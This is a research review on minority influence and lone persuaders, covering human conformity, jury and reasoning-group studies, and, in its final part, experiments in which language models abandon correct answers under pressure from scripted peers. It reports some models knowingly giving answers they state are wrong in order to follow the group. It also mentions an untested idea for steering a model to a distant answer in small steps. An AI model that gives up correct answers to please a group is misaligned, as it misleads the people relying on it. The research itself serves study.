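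Martin and Hewstone (2003) proposed that the result depends on whether listeners expect to be harmed by what the message argues for. Participants expected a single European currency to harm them at the time, and they examined a message in favor of it more closely if it came from a majority. Legalizing voluntary euthanasia threatened no such personal loss, and they examined a message in favor of it more closely if it came from a minority. Butera and colleagues also describe later work by Martin and Hewstone in which a minority's advantage appears mainly when people are moderately inclined to think about a message. People who hardly care follow the majority without much thought, and people who care a great deal examine the arguments of both sides. On this view, a lone persuader would do best on questions that are moderately important to the group.

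### Rigid and flexible minorities

Consistency can also make people reject a dissenter as dogmatic. Gabriel Mugny tried to resolve this problem by dividing Moscovici's "majority" into the authorities who set the norms and the population that lives under them. A minority has to oppose the authorities without compromise for people to recognize it as an alternative, but it can negotiate with the population it wants to win over.

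Mugny tested this with texts from ecologist, antimilitarist and xenophobic groups, among others. The two versions of each text took the same consistent position but used different slogans. In the rigid version, the group was "absolutely" in favour of extreme measures on all points, while in the flexible version it was "rather" in favour of some of them. Readers judged both versions equally consistent, but generally moved further towards the flexible group's stated position. On indirect measures, the two groups usually had the same influence.

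Rigid minorities were less persuasive when readers could attribute the rigidity to the members' psychology. In a few studies, people even moved away from a minority they considered dogmatic. This risk is greater for a lone dissenter, because one person's stubbornness is easier to blame on personality than that of several people.

### What a mistaken minority can contribute

Mugny and Moscovici both measured influence as movement towards the minority's position. In 1986, Nemeth argued that a minority can also improve other people's thinking without winning them over. Facing a majority is stressful, and stress narrows people's attention to the majority's answer. A minority causes less stress, because people assume it is wrong and do not fear its disapproval. This leaves them freer to consider other answers, and they may find solutions that neither side had suggested. Nemeth therefore expected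 people to consider more positions, whereas Moscovici had expected them to think harder about the minority's own.

In an experiment published in 1983, Nemeth and Wachtler compared the influence of majorities and minorities. Groups of six looked for a standard figure in six more complicated ones. Three contained it, but only one of these was easy to spot. Either four or two members of each group followed a script and chose the easy figure and one difficult figure. The other participants copied both answers more often when the scripted members were a majority. When the scripted members were a minority, participants more often found a correct figure that nobody had mentioned. They did not choose more wrong figures, so they were not simply trying to be different. It also made no difference whether the minority's difficult figure was correct.

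If this result extends to a single dissenter, that person could be wrong, convert nobody and still leave the group with better answers. An experimenter who counted only changes towards the dissenter's position would miss this influence. They would also miss harm if the dissent made a participant doubt a correct answer and choose a wrong one other than the dissenter's.

### One law for both directions

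Latane and Wolf rejected the idea that minorities influence people through a separate process. Their social impact theory applies the same formula, I = sN^t, to majorities and minorities.

The theory also covers people who are influenced together. They divide the impact among themselves, so each of N targets feels an impact of I = sN^(−t). Because additional sources increase the impact, a member of one faction facing another feels more impact if the opposing faction is larger and less if their own is larger.

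If one persuader faces six others, all equally strong and close, and t is one half, the persuader feels 6^0.5, or about 2.45, times the impact that one person has on one target. Each of the six faces only the persuader and shares the impact with five others, so each feels 6^(−0.5), or about 0.41, times that one-to-one impact. The persuader feels six times as much pressure as each member of the majority, but each member still feels some, so explaining why a few people give way doesn't require a special process for minorities.

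Latane and Wolf support the formula partly with a field experiment by Latane and Davis, who asked 1,008 people on the Ohio State University campus to sign a questionnaire about local newspapers in either a "yes" or a "no" column. Some columns already held signatures. One earlier signature swayed 20% of the people who would otherwise have signed on the opposite side, and each further signature had a smaller effect. The best-fitting formula was I = 24N^0.38. One stranger's signature had far more effect than one scripted opponent in Asch's classroom, probably because people had no firm opinion about newspapers and could not check the answer by looking.

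There is less evidence on minorities. In the 1977 experiment with one to four dissenters, an exponent of one half fitted the results slightly better than a straight line, but the sizes of the factions kept changing as people switched sides. Davis and Latane instead asked people how much they would like a stranger whom up to 24 acquaintances had each described with one positive or negative word. The minority's descriptions reduced the effect of the majority's in a regular way, and early descriptions counted more than later ones. This measurement is cleaner, but the participants were combining information about someone they had never met, so they had no existing position for a minority to change.

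The two theories also differ in what they try to explain. Latane and Wolf predict how much influence a faction will have, but say they make no prediction about whether a change is public or private. They also hold that majority and minority influence differ only in amount. That claim is hard to reconcile with results like those of Tafani and colleagues, where the majority had more influence in public and the minority had more on a deeper measure. If the two differed only in amount, the stronger one should have been ahead on both measures. But social impact theory better explains the public answers to the blue slides, where larger factions generally had more influence.

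### Public and private measures across 97 experiments

In 1994, Wood and four colleagues combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. According to *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996), such experiments usually define a minority as a person or small group that argues against the prevailing view, often with no special competence or status. This definition covers a lone persuader as well as the pairs in Moscovici's experiments and the written statements in Mugny's.

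According to Butera and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that minorities generally have more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones, as Moscovici had predicted. Public results therefore tend to understate minorities' influence. The meta-analysis did not support the prediction that majorities influence only what people say in public.

The meta-analysis also compared two ways of creating a minority in an experiment. Some minorities belonged to a recognizable social group, typically one that the wider society regarded as deviant, while others were minorities only because the experimenter said that few people held their view. The gap between indirect and direct influence was larger for the first kind. Someone who is merely outnumbered on a question is closer to the second kind, for which the evidence of hidden conversion is weaker.

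## Lone persuaders in human juries and problem-solving groups, from the 1970s

In the experiments with lines and coloured slides, dissenters could only repeat an answer, and one person who keeps repeating an odd answer can look foolish. Asch once put a single scripted peer who gave wrong answers among 16 real participants. According to *Active Minorities and Social Influence* (Russ, 1987), the participants laughed at the peer or ignored the answers, but they did not laugh when two peers gave wrong answers.

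A lone persuader did better in an experiment that Moscovici and Claude Faucheux published in 1972, where the task had no single right answer. For each drawing in a series, participants said whether they preferred to go by its size, colour, shape or lines. One scripted peer always said colour, and the others chose colour more often than a control group did. In a later version, an assistant wrote everyone's answers on a large board, which made it obvious that nothing affected the peer's answer. The others then chose colour less often in the second half of the session than in the first.

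A lone persuader on a jury or in a problem-solving group can give reasons as well as persist.

### A mock jury and the head of the table

In 1974 Nemeth and Wachtler had groups of men act as the jury in a civil case. A washing machine repairman had broken his leg in a customer's home because of the customer's negligence. Insurance had covered his lost wages and hospital bills, and the jury had to agree unanimously on a sum for his pain and suffering. One juror was scripted to argue for $3,000. The real participants initially favoured $14,670 on average, and none favoured less than $8,000.

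Nemeth and Wachtler varied where this juror sat and whether he chose the seat himself. He influenced the others only when he chose the chair at the head of the table. He had no influence when the experimenters assigned him that same chair or when he sat at the side. Nemeth and Wachtler concluded that choosing the head seat made him appear confident, and that this gave him influence.

The juror's arguments had an effect in only one of the four conditions, which is weak support for a theory of confidence. Nemeth and Wachtler attributed the failures to the sum he argued for, which was so low that the discussions turned hostile. One participant offered to break the scripted juror's leg after the session so that he would know how it felt.

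Russ tested their explanation with the same case. Four or five real participants deliberated with one scripted juror, whose figure was either close to theirs or far from it. Some juries had to reach a unanimous decision, while others needed only a majority. A scripted juror with a close figure had the most influence under the unanimity rule and the least under the majority rule. One with a distant figure had intermediate influence under both rules. A close figure therefore helped only when the others needed the dissenter's vote, which suggests that part of a lone juror's influence comes from bargaining power rather than persuasion. Male and female dissenters moved the groups equally, but participants of both sexes thought the women were less influential.

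The voting rule also changes the discussion. In mock juries that Nemeth studied in 1977, groups that needed only two thirds of the votes usually stopped well short of full agreement. Groups that needed unanimity took longer, exchanged more information and opinions, and reported more conflict.

### How often a lone juror wins

In the 1957 film *Twelve Angry Men*, one juror holds out for acquittal and wins over the other eleven. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel gathered the first systematic evidence on how often this happens for their book *The American Jury* (1966). They interviewed jurors from 225 criminal trials and reconstructed each jury's first ballot. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) report in *Jury Decision Making* that the side with the most votes on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel estimated that a minority reverses the majority in about one case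 in ten, but that figure includes minorities of every size, even five jurors against seven.

Kalven and Zeisel also studied hung juries, which fail to agree on a verdict and made up 5.5% of the trials in their main survey. In a sample of 48 hung juries, 42% had only one or two holdouts on the final vote. But most juries that ended this way had been substantially divided on the first ballot, according to *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2003). Kalven and Zeisel inferred that people who hold out to the end need "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations."

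Devine and colleagues pooled many studies that recorded both the initial split and the outcome. The table adds together their counts for dissenters who favoured acquittal and those who favoured conviction.

| Jury size | Dissenters at the start | Juries | Majority's verdict | Dissenters' verdict | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 37 | 34 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 31 | 24 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 3 | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
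| 12 | 4 | 36 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 357 | 314 | 6 | 37 |
| 6 | 2 | 709 | 437 | 84 | 188 |

In 37 cases, no lone dissenter won over a jury of twelve. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, but the larger sample of six-person juries suggests it is much lower. In six-person juries, a lone dissenter won 1.7% of the time and hung the jury 10% of the time. Two dissenters out of six won 12% of the time, about seven times as often as one.

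These counts come largely from mock juries, which often had about 30 minutes to deliberate and hang more often than real ones. A verdict for the majority also doesn't always mean the dissenter gave in, since some mock juries, including Nemeth's, could decide without a unanimous vote.

Dissenters also prevailed more often when they favoured acquittal. In six-person juries, lone dissenters who favoured acquittal won 5 times out of 164, while those who favoured conviction won once out of 193. When there were two dissenters, they won 20% of the time if they favoured acquittal and 3% if they favoured conviction. The likely reason is that criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a dissenter who favours acquittal only has to persuade the other jurors that a reasonable doubt exists.

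Evidence from real trials is more favourable to minorities, but it is weak evidence about lone dissenters. Hans and colleagues surveyed jurors in felony trials in four American courts in 2000 and 2001. Of 89 juries with a strong first-ballot majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. An eight-to-four majority could count as strong, so these 14 reversals may have started with several dissenters. About four in ten jurors also said that their jury first voted midway through deliberations or later, when a dissenter could already have persuaded others or lost allies.

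### Jurors who give in without agreeing

Unanimous verdicts can hide disagreement. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analyzed 367 trials from the same survey, which asked jurors what verdict they would have given if the decision had been theirs alone. Depending on how they defined the jury's verdict, between 38% and 54% of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently. Juries that reached a verdict despite such private dissent most often had one dissenter.

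Most jurors who privately disagreed with the majority went along with the verdict. Among 167 jurors who privately favoured acquittal while the majority favoured conviction, 35% held out and hung the jury, compared with 12.5% of the 184 who favoured conviction against a majority for acquittal. Jurors who gave in were less certain of their first vote than holdouts, and more often said they had lacked time to express their views. Race, education and gender did not differ significantly between jurors in the majority, holdouts and those who gave in.

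This looks like compliance on a large scale, outside the laboratory and with serious consequences. But the question was ambiguous, so some jurors may have reported the view they held before deliberating, and others may have ignored the judge's instructions on the law when imagining how they would decide alone. Similarly, when a lone persuader wins over a jury, the last jurors to change their votes may be giving in to a new majority rather than being persuaded.

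### Refuting arguments and winning defectors

The juror in *Twelve Angry Men* answers the others' arguments and gains supporters as he goes, and either could explain his success. Russell Clark tested both in *Minority influence* (1990). The more of the majority's arguments the minority refuted, the further people moved towards its position. They also moved further when more members of the majority had switched to the minority.

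In a live group, the two effects probably occur in sequence. A lone persuader has no defectors to point to at first, so something else, such as a good refutation, has to win the first convert. That convert then makes it harder to dismiss the persuader as an eccentric. This account fits Norbert Kerr's 1981 finding that mock juries usually start moving slowly, speed up as they near agreement and seldom reverse direction. The first juror to change sides predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did. This doesn't prove that the first defection caused the later ones, since strong arguments could have produced all of them.

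In 1984, Garold Stasser and colleagues tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of how many people supported each side. They assembled mock juries in which two thirds of the members initially favoured one verdict, and in some juries they had two members of this majority argue for the other side. Whether jurors changed their minds depended on how many arguments each verdict received, not on how many people had initially supported it. This suggests that a lone persuader is at a disadvantage partly because eleven people can usually think of more arguments than one. Refuting some of those arguments would reduce the majority's lead in arguments, even before any other juror changed sides.

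However, arguments may matter mostly at the start. Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod studied mock juries deciding three charges and found that the content of the discussion improved their predictions most for the first charge. Devine and colleagues take this to mean that discussion can influence early votes, while faction size largely determines later ones.

The order in which people talk to one another can also protect a minority. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori (1995) gave six-person juries a capital case on which four members disagreed with the other two. Juries that discussed the case together from the start usually chose the death penalty. Others first split into two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, so the dissenters were in the majority there before they were outnumbered in the full jury. None of these juries chose the death penalty, and most could not reach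 agreement.

### Answers that one person can demonstrate

Psychologists call a question judgmental when its answer depends on values, taste or uncertain estimates. The right sum for a broken leg is an example, since no argument could prove that it was $3,000. Intellective tasks, such as mathematical problems, are at the other end of the scale and have an answer that people can demonstrate to be correct. To demonstrate it to a group, the member with the right answer needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it, and the others need to understand enough to follow. A verdict in a criminal trial lies somewhere between the two, since jurors can check some facts but still have to judge whether a doubt is reasonable.

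In 1973, James Davis introduced social decision schemes, which describe how groups turn their members' initial answers into a group decision. A scheme assigns a probability to each possible group decision for every way the members might be divided at the start. Under a scheme called "truth wins", a group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must have it. Under simple majority rule, at least three members of a group of five must have it.

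Suppose four members of a five-person group give a wrong answer and one gives the right answer. The truth-wins scheme predicts that the group will end up right, while the other two schemes predict that it will end up wrong. If 20% of people can solve the problem alone, the chance that nobody in a random group of five can solve it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that exactly one person can is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4, or about 41%.

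| Scheme | Correct members needed | Prediction with one correct member | Share of all groups that end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | Right | 67% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | Wrong | 26% |
| Majority rule | 3 | Wrong | 6% |

The 41-point gap between the first two schemes comes entirely from groups in which one correct person faces four others. A researcher can therefore estimate how often lone correct members succeed by comparing group and individual success rates, as long as groups rarely discover the answer during discussion.

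On some problems, groups do at least as well as truth wins predicts. In the Wason selection task, people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 10% to 20% of people solved it alone, but 70% to 80% did after discussing it in small groups. Discussion does not always help this much. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help when members share an incentive but disagree, and exchange arguments with an open mind.

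### Whether arguments or confidence persuade

A person who has solved a problem may persuade the others with a sound argument or by seeming more certain than they are. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate these explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They chose problems on which arguments should matter most.

The first experiment removed every sign of confidence. In Paris, 42 students solved short problems with tempting wrong answers, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people want to say 10. Each student then read a printed argument by an earlier participant. Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. No one changed their mind in the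 35 cases where a student had been right and read an argument for the wrong answer.

In a second experiment, 215 people online read that Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and that Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. They had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave that answer for that reason, 39% changed their minds after reading an argument like the one above for the correct answer. The more confident half were no less likely to change their minds than the rest.

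Trouche and colleagues tested whether the argument persuaded people merely by sounding clever. They changed the puzzle so that the same argument no longer proved anything, and only 1 of the 26 people who had answered the new version correctly was persuaded by it.

The third experiment tested lone persuaders directly. Students at the University of Neuchâtel individually answered the puzzle about Linda and rated their confidence, then discussed it in groups of three to five. In 11 of the groups that the researchers analyzed, at least one member had the right answer with a proper justification, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of them, a single member was right and all the others agreed on a wrong answer. The correct members also prevailed in the four groups where someone else was the most confident. The researchers excluded one other group, which failed despite having a correct member,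 because its members had reasonably argued that some people are neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried.

A later test suggests that many students had understood the argument rather than just gone along with it. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 then solved two new versions alone, including one whose correct answer was that nobody could tell. The other 24 had agreed with a correct answer that they could not reliably reproduce, so counting every member of a successful group as persuaded would overstate how many had changed their view.

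The same pattern appeared among French schoolchildren aged about ten on two of three arithmetic problems. Groups adopted the right answer in 14 of the 15 cases where a member had it, and in 12 of those only one child had started with it. On the third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, they adopted it in only 8 of 13 such cases. Confidence also made more difference on that problem. When a child with the right answer was not the most confident member, the group still ended up right in 11 of 12 cases on the first two problems, but in only 4 of 7 on the third. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child who understood the problem may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate who had an intuitive but wrong answer.

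Other researchers have found a larger role for confidence, even on problems with demonstrable answers. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson (2013) found that people who alone had the right answer sometimes failed to mention it because they were unsure of themselves. Some of these people may have guessed and so had no argument to offer.

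In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive solution. The solution spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. On problems like this, a lone persuader who repeated the right answer consistently, as Moscovici advised, but gave no reasons would probably convince no one.

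## Language models in Asch's experiment, from 2024

Most researchers who test a language model in Asch's experiment keep only the questions it answers correctly on its own. They then ask those questions again, with wrong answers from scripted peers in the prompt.

### Two early tests

Earlier papers had reported that models sometimes side with their peers. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2024) was the first systematic study of when they do. The study presented each question as a dialogue in which one to nine participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. It tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, small open-weight models that newer ones have since superseded.

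All four models conformed to some degree. Llama 3 gave the peers' answer more often as the number of peers grew, on both factual questions and political opinions. When the peers gave a random mix of wrong answers, adding more peers hardly changed its accuracy, so the longer dialogue alone did not cause the conformity.

The peers' wording also affected conformity. A conversational phrase such as "I think it is Kings" drew more conformity than the bare word "Kings", and a confident phrase drew even more. Hesitant peers had less influence on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but more influence on Mistral and Qwen2, which is hard to explain if models give more weight to peers who seem sure.

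Difficulty was the best predictor of when a model would conform. Llama 3 conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78 across 57 school and university subjects). All four models also conformed more on questions where they were initially less confident. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced conformity in every model. This is some evidence against the suspicion that models conform because developers train them to be agreeable.

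In January 2025, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, released BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which were among the strongest of the time. In the main condition, six scripted peers all gave a wrong answer and the model answered last. Two further conditions gave the peers a record. In one, they had been right in earlier rounds before they gave a wrong answer. In the other, they had been wrong in earlier rounds before they gave the right one. Weng and colleagues scored all three conditions with the same formula:

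rate = questions answered correctly alone but wrongly with peers ÷ questions answered correctly alone

The formula counts every new error, including answers that no peer gave, so its result can be higher than the conformity rate as Soffer and colleagues define it. The table shows the largest model from each series.

| Model | Peers wrong, no record | Peers wrong after being right | Peers right after being wrong |
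|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Only the first two columns measure anything like conformity. In the last column, the peers give the right answer and the model abandons it. Weng and colleagues interpret this as learned distrust.

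Smaller models conformed far more often. When six peers without a record were wrong, Qwen2 7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers, and Llama 3 8B lost 61.1%.

The results for Llama 3 70B suggest that the peers did not cause every error in the first column. The model lost 14.7% of its correct answers, but its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 percentage points. Unless it could solve very few questions alone, it must also have corrected many wrong answers, even though all six peers were wrong. Following the peers cannot explain those corrections, so ordinary instability in the model's answers probably caused some of the losses too.

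### Open models in 2026

Soffer and colleagues found in 2026 that 12 language models conformed on an average of 13.3% of trials, compared with about 32% for Asch's students. Llama 3.2 3B was an outlier, conforming on 40.8% of trials, while none of the other 11 models conformed on more than 16.9%. Without Llama 3.2 3B, the average would be about 10.8%.

Conformity was again higher where models were less accurate on their own. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other 11. The six models that solved at least 70% of the items alone conformed on 10.4% of trials. Size seemed to matter mainly because larger models solved more items. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering cut the average conformity rate from 13.3% to 6.7%.

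Part of the link with difficulty may be an artefact. On a hard task, more of the correct answers a model gives alone are lucky guesses, which are likely to change whenever the prompt does. Soffer and colleagues did not measure how often the models would have changed these answers without peers.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, ran the test with images. They showed 12 open-weight models lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots, and asked which of two options matched a reference. They kept only the images for which a model, answering alone, put all its probability on the right option. They then showed the model up to ten wrong replies and recorded the probability it gave to the wrong option.

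Most models became steadily more likely to give the wrong answer as peers' replies were added, and some ended up agreeing with the peers almost every time. A few of the larger models levelled off at three or four peers, as Asch's students did. Bellina and colleagues also varied the difference between two colours in ten steps and found that Qwen2.5 32B conformed more when the colours were harder to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity.

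These models conformed far more than those in the study by Soffer and colleagues, even though the images had passed a stricter filter. The peers' wording may be one reason. Bellina and colleagues used natural phrases such as "I think the answer is B", while Soffer and colleagues listed only the answer letters. Zhu and colleagues had found that natural phrasing increases conformity. Comparing colours in an image may also be harder for these models than their perfect scores suggest.

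Two of the studies measured confidence. Zhu and colleagues found that it protected a model from group pressure, but Bellina and colleagues found no consistent effect once they took difficulty into account. The filter could explain the difference, because confidence varies little across images that a model always gets right.

More capable models are not necessarily more independent either. In simulated social situations, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest models it covers, and 64% for GPT-4o mini, the weakest. Llama 3.3 70B reached 92%. On social and workplace scenarios, every model exceeded 84%.

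### One hundred answers to the same question

Most of this evidence comes from open models much less capable than the best commercial ones. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran their experiment on six frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled in a blank in a sentence instead of comparing lines as Asch's subjects did. This task is close to the word prediction that developers train language models to do.

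One of the ten sentences says that hikers were motivated by stories of the view at the top, with the adjective before "view" left blank. Each model filled the blank 100 times, each time in a new chat, and any word it wrote at least five times counted as one of its preferred words. GPT-6 Sol's preferred words included "breathtaking", its most frequent choice, and "spectacular". GPT-5.6 Terra then supplied words that GPT-6 Sol had never written, at three distances in meaning from "breathtaking". "Astonishing" was near, "impressive" was at a medium distance and "obstructed" was far.

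The test itself was a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers. The model answered it 100 times alone, and the word of the pair that it chose less often became the rival. It then answered 100 times after one other participant had chosen the rival, and 100 times each after two, five and ten had done so. If s_n is the rival's share of the valid answers given with n other participants, and s_0 is its share when the model answers alone, then:

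shift = s_n − s_0

When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" in 100 trials. It chose "spectacular" in 9% of trials when one other participant favored that word, 99% with two and 100% with five. It never chose "obstructed" over "breathtaking", even when ten participants favored "obstructed".

The averages across models and sentences follow the same pattern. When the rival was another of the model's preferred words, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. With ten participants, the average shift was 30 points for near words, 24 for medium ones and about zero for far ones. For every kind of question that showed a shift, the average changed by less than 3 points between five and ten participants. Asch's error rates levelled off in a similar way. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested no group sizes between two and five, so their results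 don't show exactly where the levelling off begins.

With ten participants and a preferred rival, the shift toward the group ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On two questions, there was a significant shift away from the group. In one of them, a model answering alone called a gallery "deserted" rather than "empty" in 43% of trials, but in only 2% after five participants had chosen "deserted".

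Sampling the same question repeatedly shows small changes that a single answer would miss, but it doesn't make ten sentences representative. The results for preferred rivals rest on 36 questions, of which Gemini 4 Argon contributed two and Claude Opus 5.5 eight. The method also slightly exaggerates the shift when a model is evenly split between two words. Chance then decides which word comes second when the model answers alone, and that word's starting share is too low by about 4 points on average, which is not enough to explain a shift of 22 points.

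### One participant and one opponent

Asch's students erred on 3.6% of trials when they faced a single opponent, compared with under 1% when they judged alone. The frontier models look very easily led by comparison, since they shifted by 22 points and the students by only about 3.

But the two tasks differ. Only one of Asch's lines was the right length, and anyone could see which. "Spectacular" and "breathtaking" both fit the sentence, so a model can switch between them without making a mistake. A word far in meaning is the closest equivalent of a plainly wrong line. With such words, one participant had practically no effect, and neither did ten. Asch's students sometimes yielded even when the lines differed by seven inches. The frontier models seem harder to sway than people when the answer is clearly wrong, although a word with the wrong meaning may be more obvious to a model than a wrong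 line is to a student.

The Ohio State newspaper questionnaire is a better human comparison for the models' 22-point shift, because it had no right answer either. One stranger's signature swayed 20% of the people who would otherwise have signed on the opposite side. The figures have different denominators, since the models' shift is a share of all answers, but they suggest that both models and people follow a single opinion fairly readily when they have little reason to prefer one answer.

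Neither comparison measures a lone persuader in a group, because no other peer contradicts the one who speaks. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest a strategy that such a persuader might use, but they did not test it. The persuader would lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps.

### When the prompt names the experiment

Asch's experiment appears in many textbooks, so a language model has probably been trained on accounts of how the subjects behaved. It might therefore act like a subject because it recognizes the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with three models. In some trials, each model was told that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's study, and in others only that it had a routine group task. Five scripted peers then gave a wrong answer, either about line lengths or about strings of symbols, which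 Bose had invented as an unfamiliar equivalent to the lines.

When the prompt did not name the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B conformed on less than 1% of trials. Naming it made almost no difference to the two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B then conformed on 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% of trials with symbols. Some of its answers included the correct length, followed by a statement that it would follow the group anyway.

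That looks more like playing a part than giving way to pressure. Bose also mentions a simpler explanation, that the words "conformity experiment" work as an instruction to conform. Llama 3.3 70B showed a clearer sign of recall. When the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony, Llama conformed on 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with the unfamiliar symbols.

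Recognition can't explain all the conformity in other studies, since Soffer and colleagues did not tell their models which experiment they were in. On their text version of the line task, every model with up to 8 billion parameters conformed on more than 32% of trials, including Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly conformed at all in Bose's unnamed condition. The results most likely differ because Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs, which small models measure poorly, while Bose's prompts apparently gave the lengths in units. If so, the same model can conform hardly at all or more often than Asch's students did, depending on how easily it can read the lines.

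### How much of the change is social

Some social cues do affect what models answer. Bito and colleagues had models vote on a fruit to display, using either named or anonymous ballots. When they added that the vote would count in a performance review, five of the six models conformed more, including GPT-5.1, which the named ballot had barely affected. GPT-5.1 also conformed more when the peers were regular teammates it would work with again.

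Four of the six models also followed a speaker more readily after reading that others had backed that speaker in past discussions. In three models, some of this influence carried over to a stranger who wore the same colour shirt as the speaker, although another model showed the reverse.

Bito and colleagues then compared the internal activity of the larger Llama 3.1 model under the two kinds of influence. Through roughly the first 25 layers, adding the sentence about the named ballot changed the activity in a different direction from adding the sentence about the peers' knowledge of the room. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different mechanisms. The evidence is weak, because two sentences about different things would probably produce different activity even if neither led to conformity.

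Bellina and colleagues found a similar effect on questions with right answers. Across 100 pairs of differently worded prompts, most of their models conformed more when told that others would see their response. Meaningless group labels can also affect conformity. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority on 16.4% of trials if the majority came from its own group and on 4.2% if it came from "Group Green". When nobody had a group, it did so on 13.3% of trials.

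All these experiments compare one kind of speaker with another. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested how much influence the wrong answer has with no speaker at all. They gave six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions from seven datasets. After a model had answered, they inserted some text, usually six repetitions of the wrong option the model was most likely to choose, and asked again. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

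| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named peers in conversation | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The expert panel added 12.9 points to the effect of the bare answer, while the numbered persons reduced it by 9.1 points. Comparing the panel only with a request to double-check would have made the whole 69-point gap look like deference to experts. Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational, meaning that the models treat the repeated answer as evidence, whoever gives it.

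One objection is that the models may have assumed the bare answer came from the user. Unlabeled text in a chat normally does, and models often defer to users. This would explain why, in a smaller test with two of the models, a single bare line overturned 91.6% of correct answers and a single named speaker only 51.3%. However, the wrong answer still overturned 67.7% when Hu and Qu presented it as part of a corrupted log, which a user would be unlikely to vouch for.

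Zhu and colleagues had earlier found another sign that the text itself affects conformity. When they replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence in which an organiser reported that everyone had chosen the same option, the model conformed less, even though it was given the same information about the majority.

Hu and Qu's figure should not be applied to frontier models. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, and the far words in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment had almost no influence even when ten participants repeated them.

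Models also change answers without any new information, for example after a request to double-check, as in the first row of the table. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in groups of five copies of GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. The copies first answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: after a request to reconsider alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. The others' answers were real model outputs rather than scripted ones, so some were right.

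The copies changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider alone and 46.9% after seeing the others' answers, so most of the changes they made after seeing those answers would probably have happened anyway. Hao and colleagues therefore counted a change as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone and then adopted a peer's answer. By this stricter measure, the copies conformed in 960 of 3,277 cases (29.3%).

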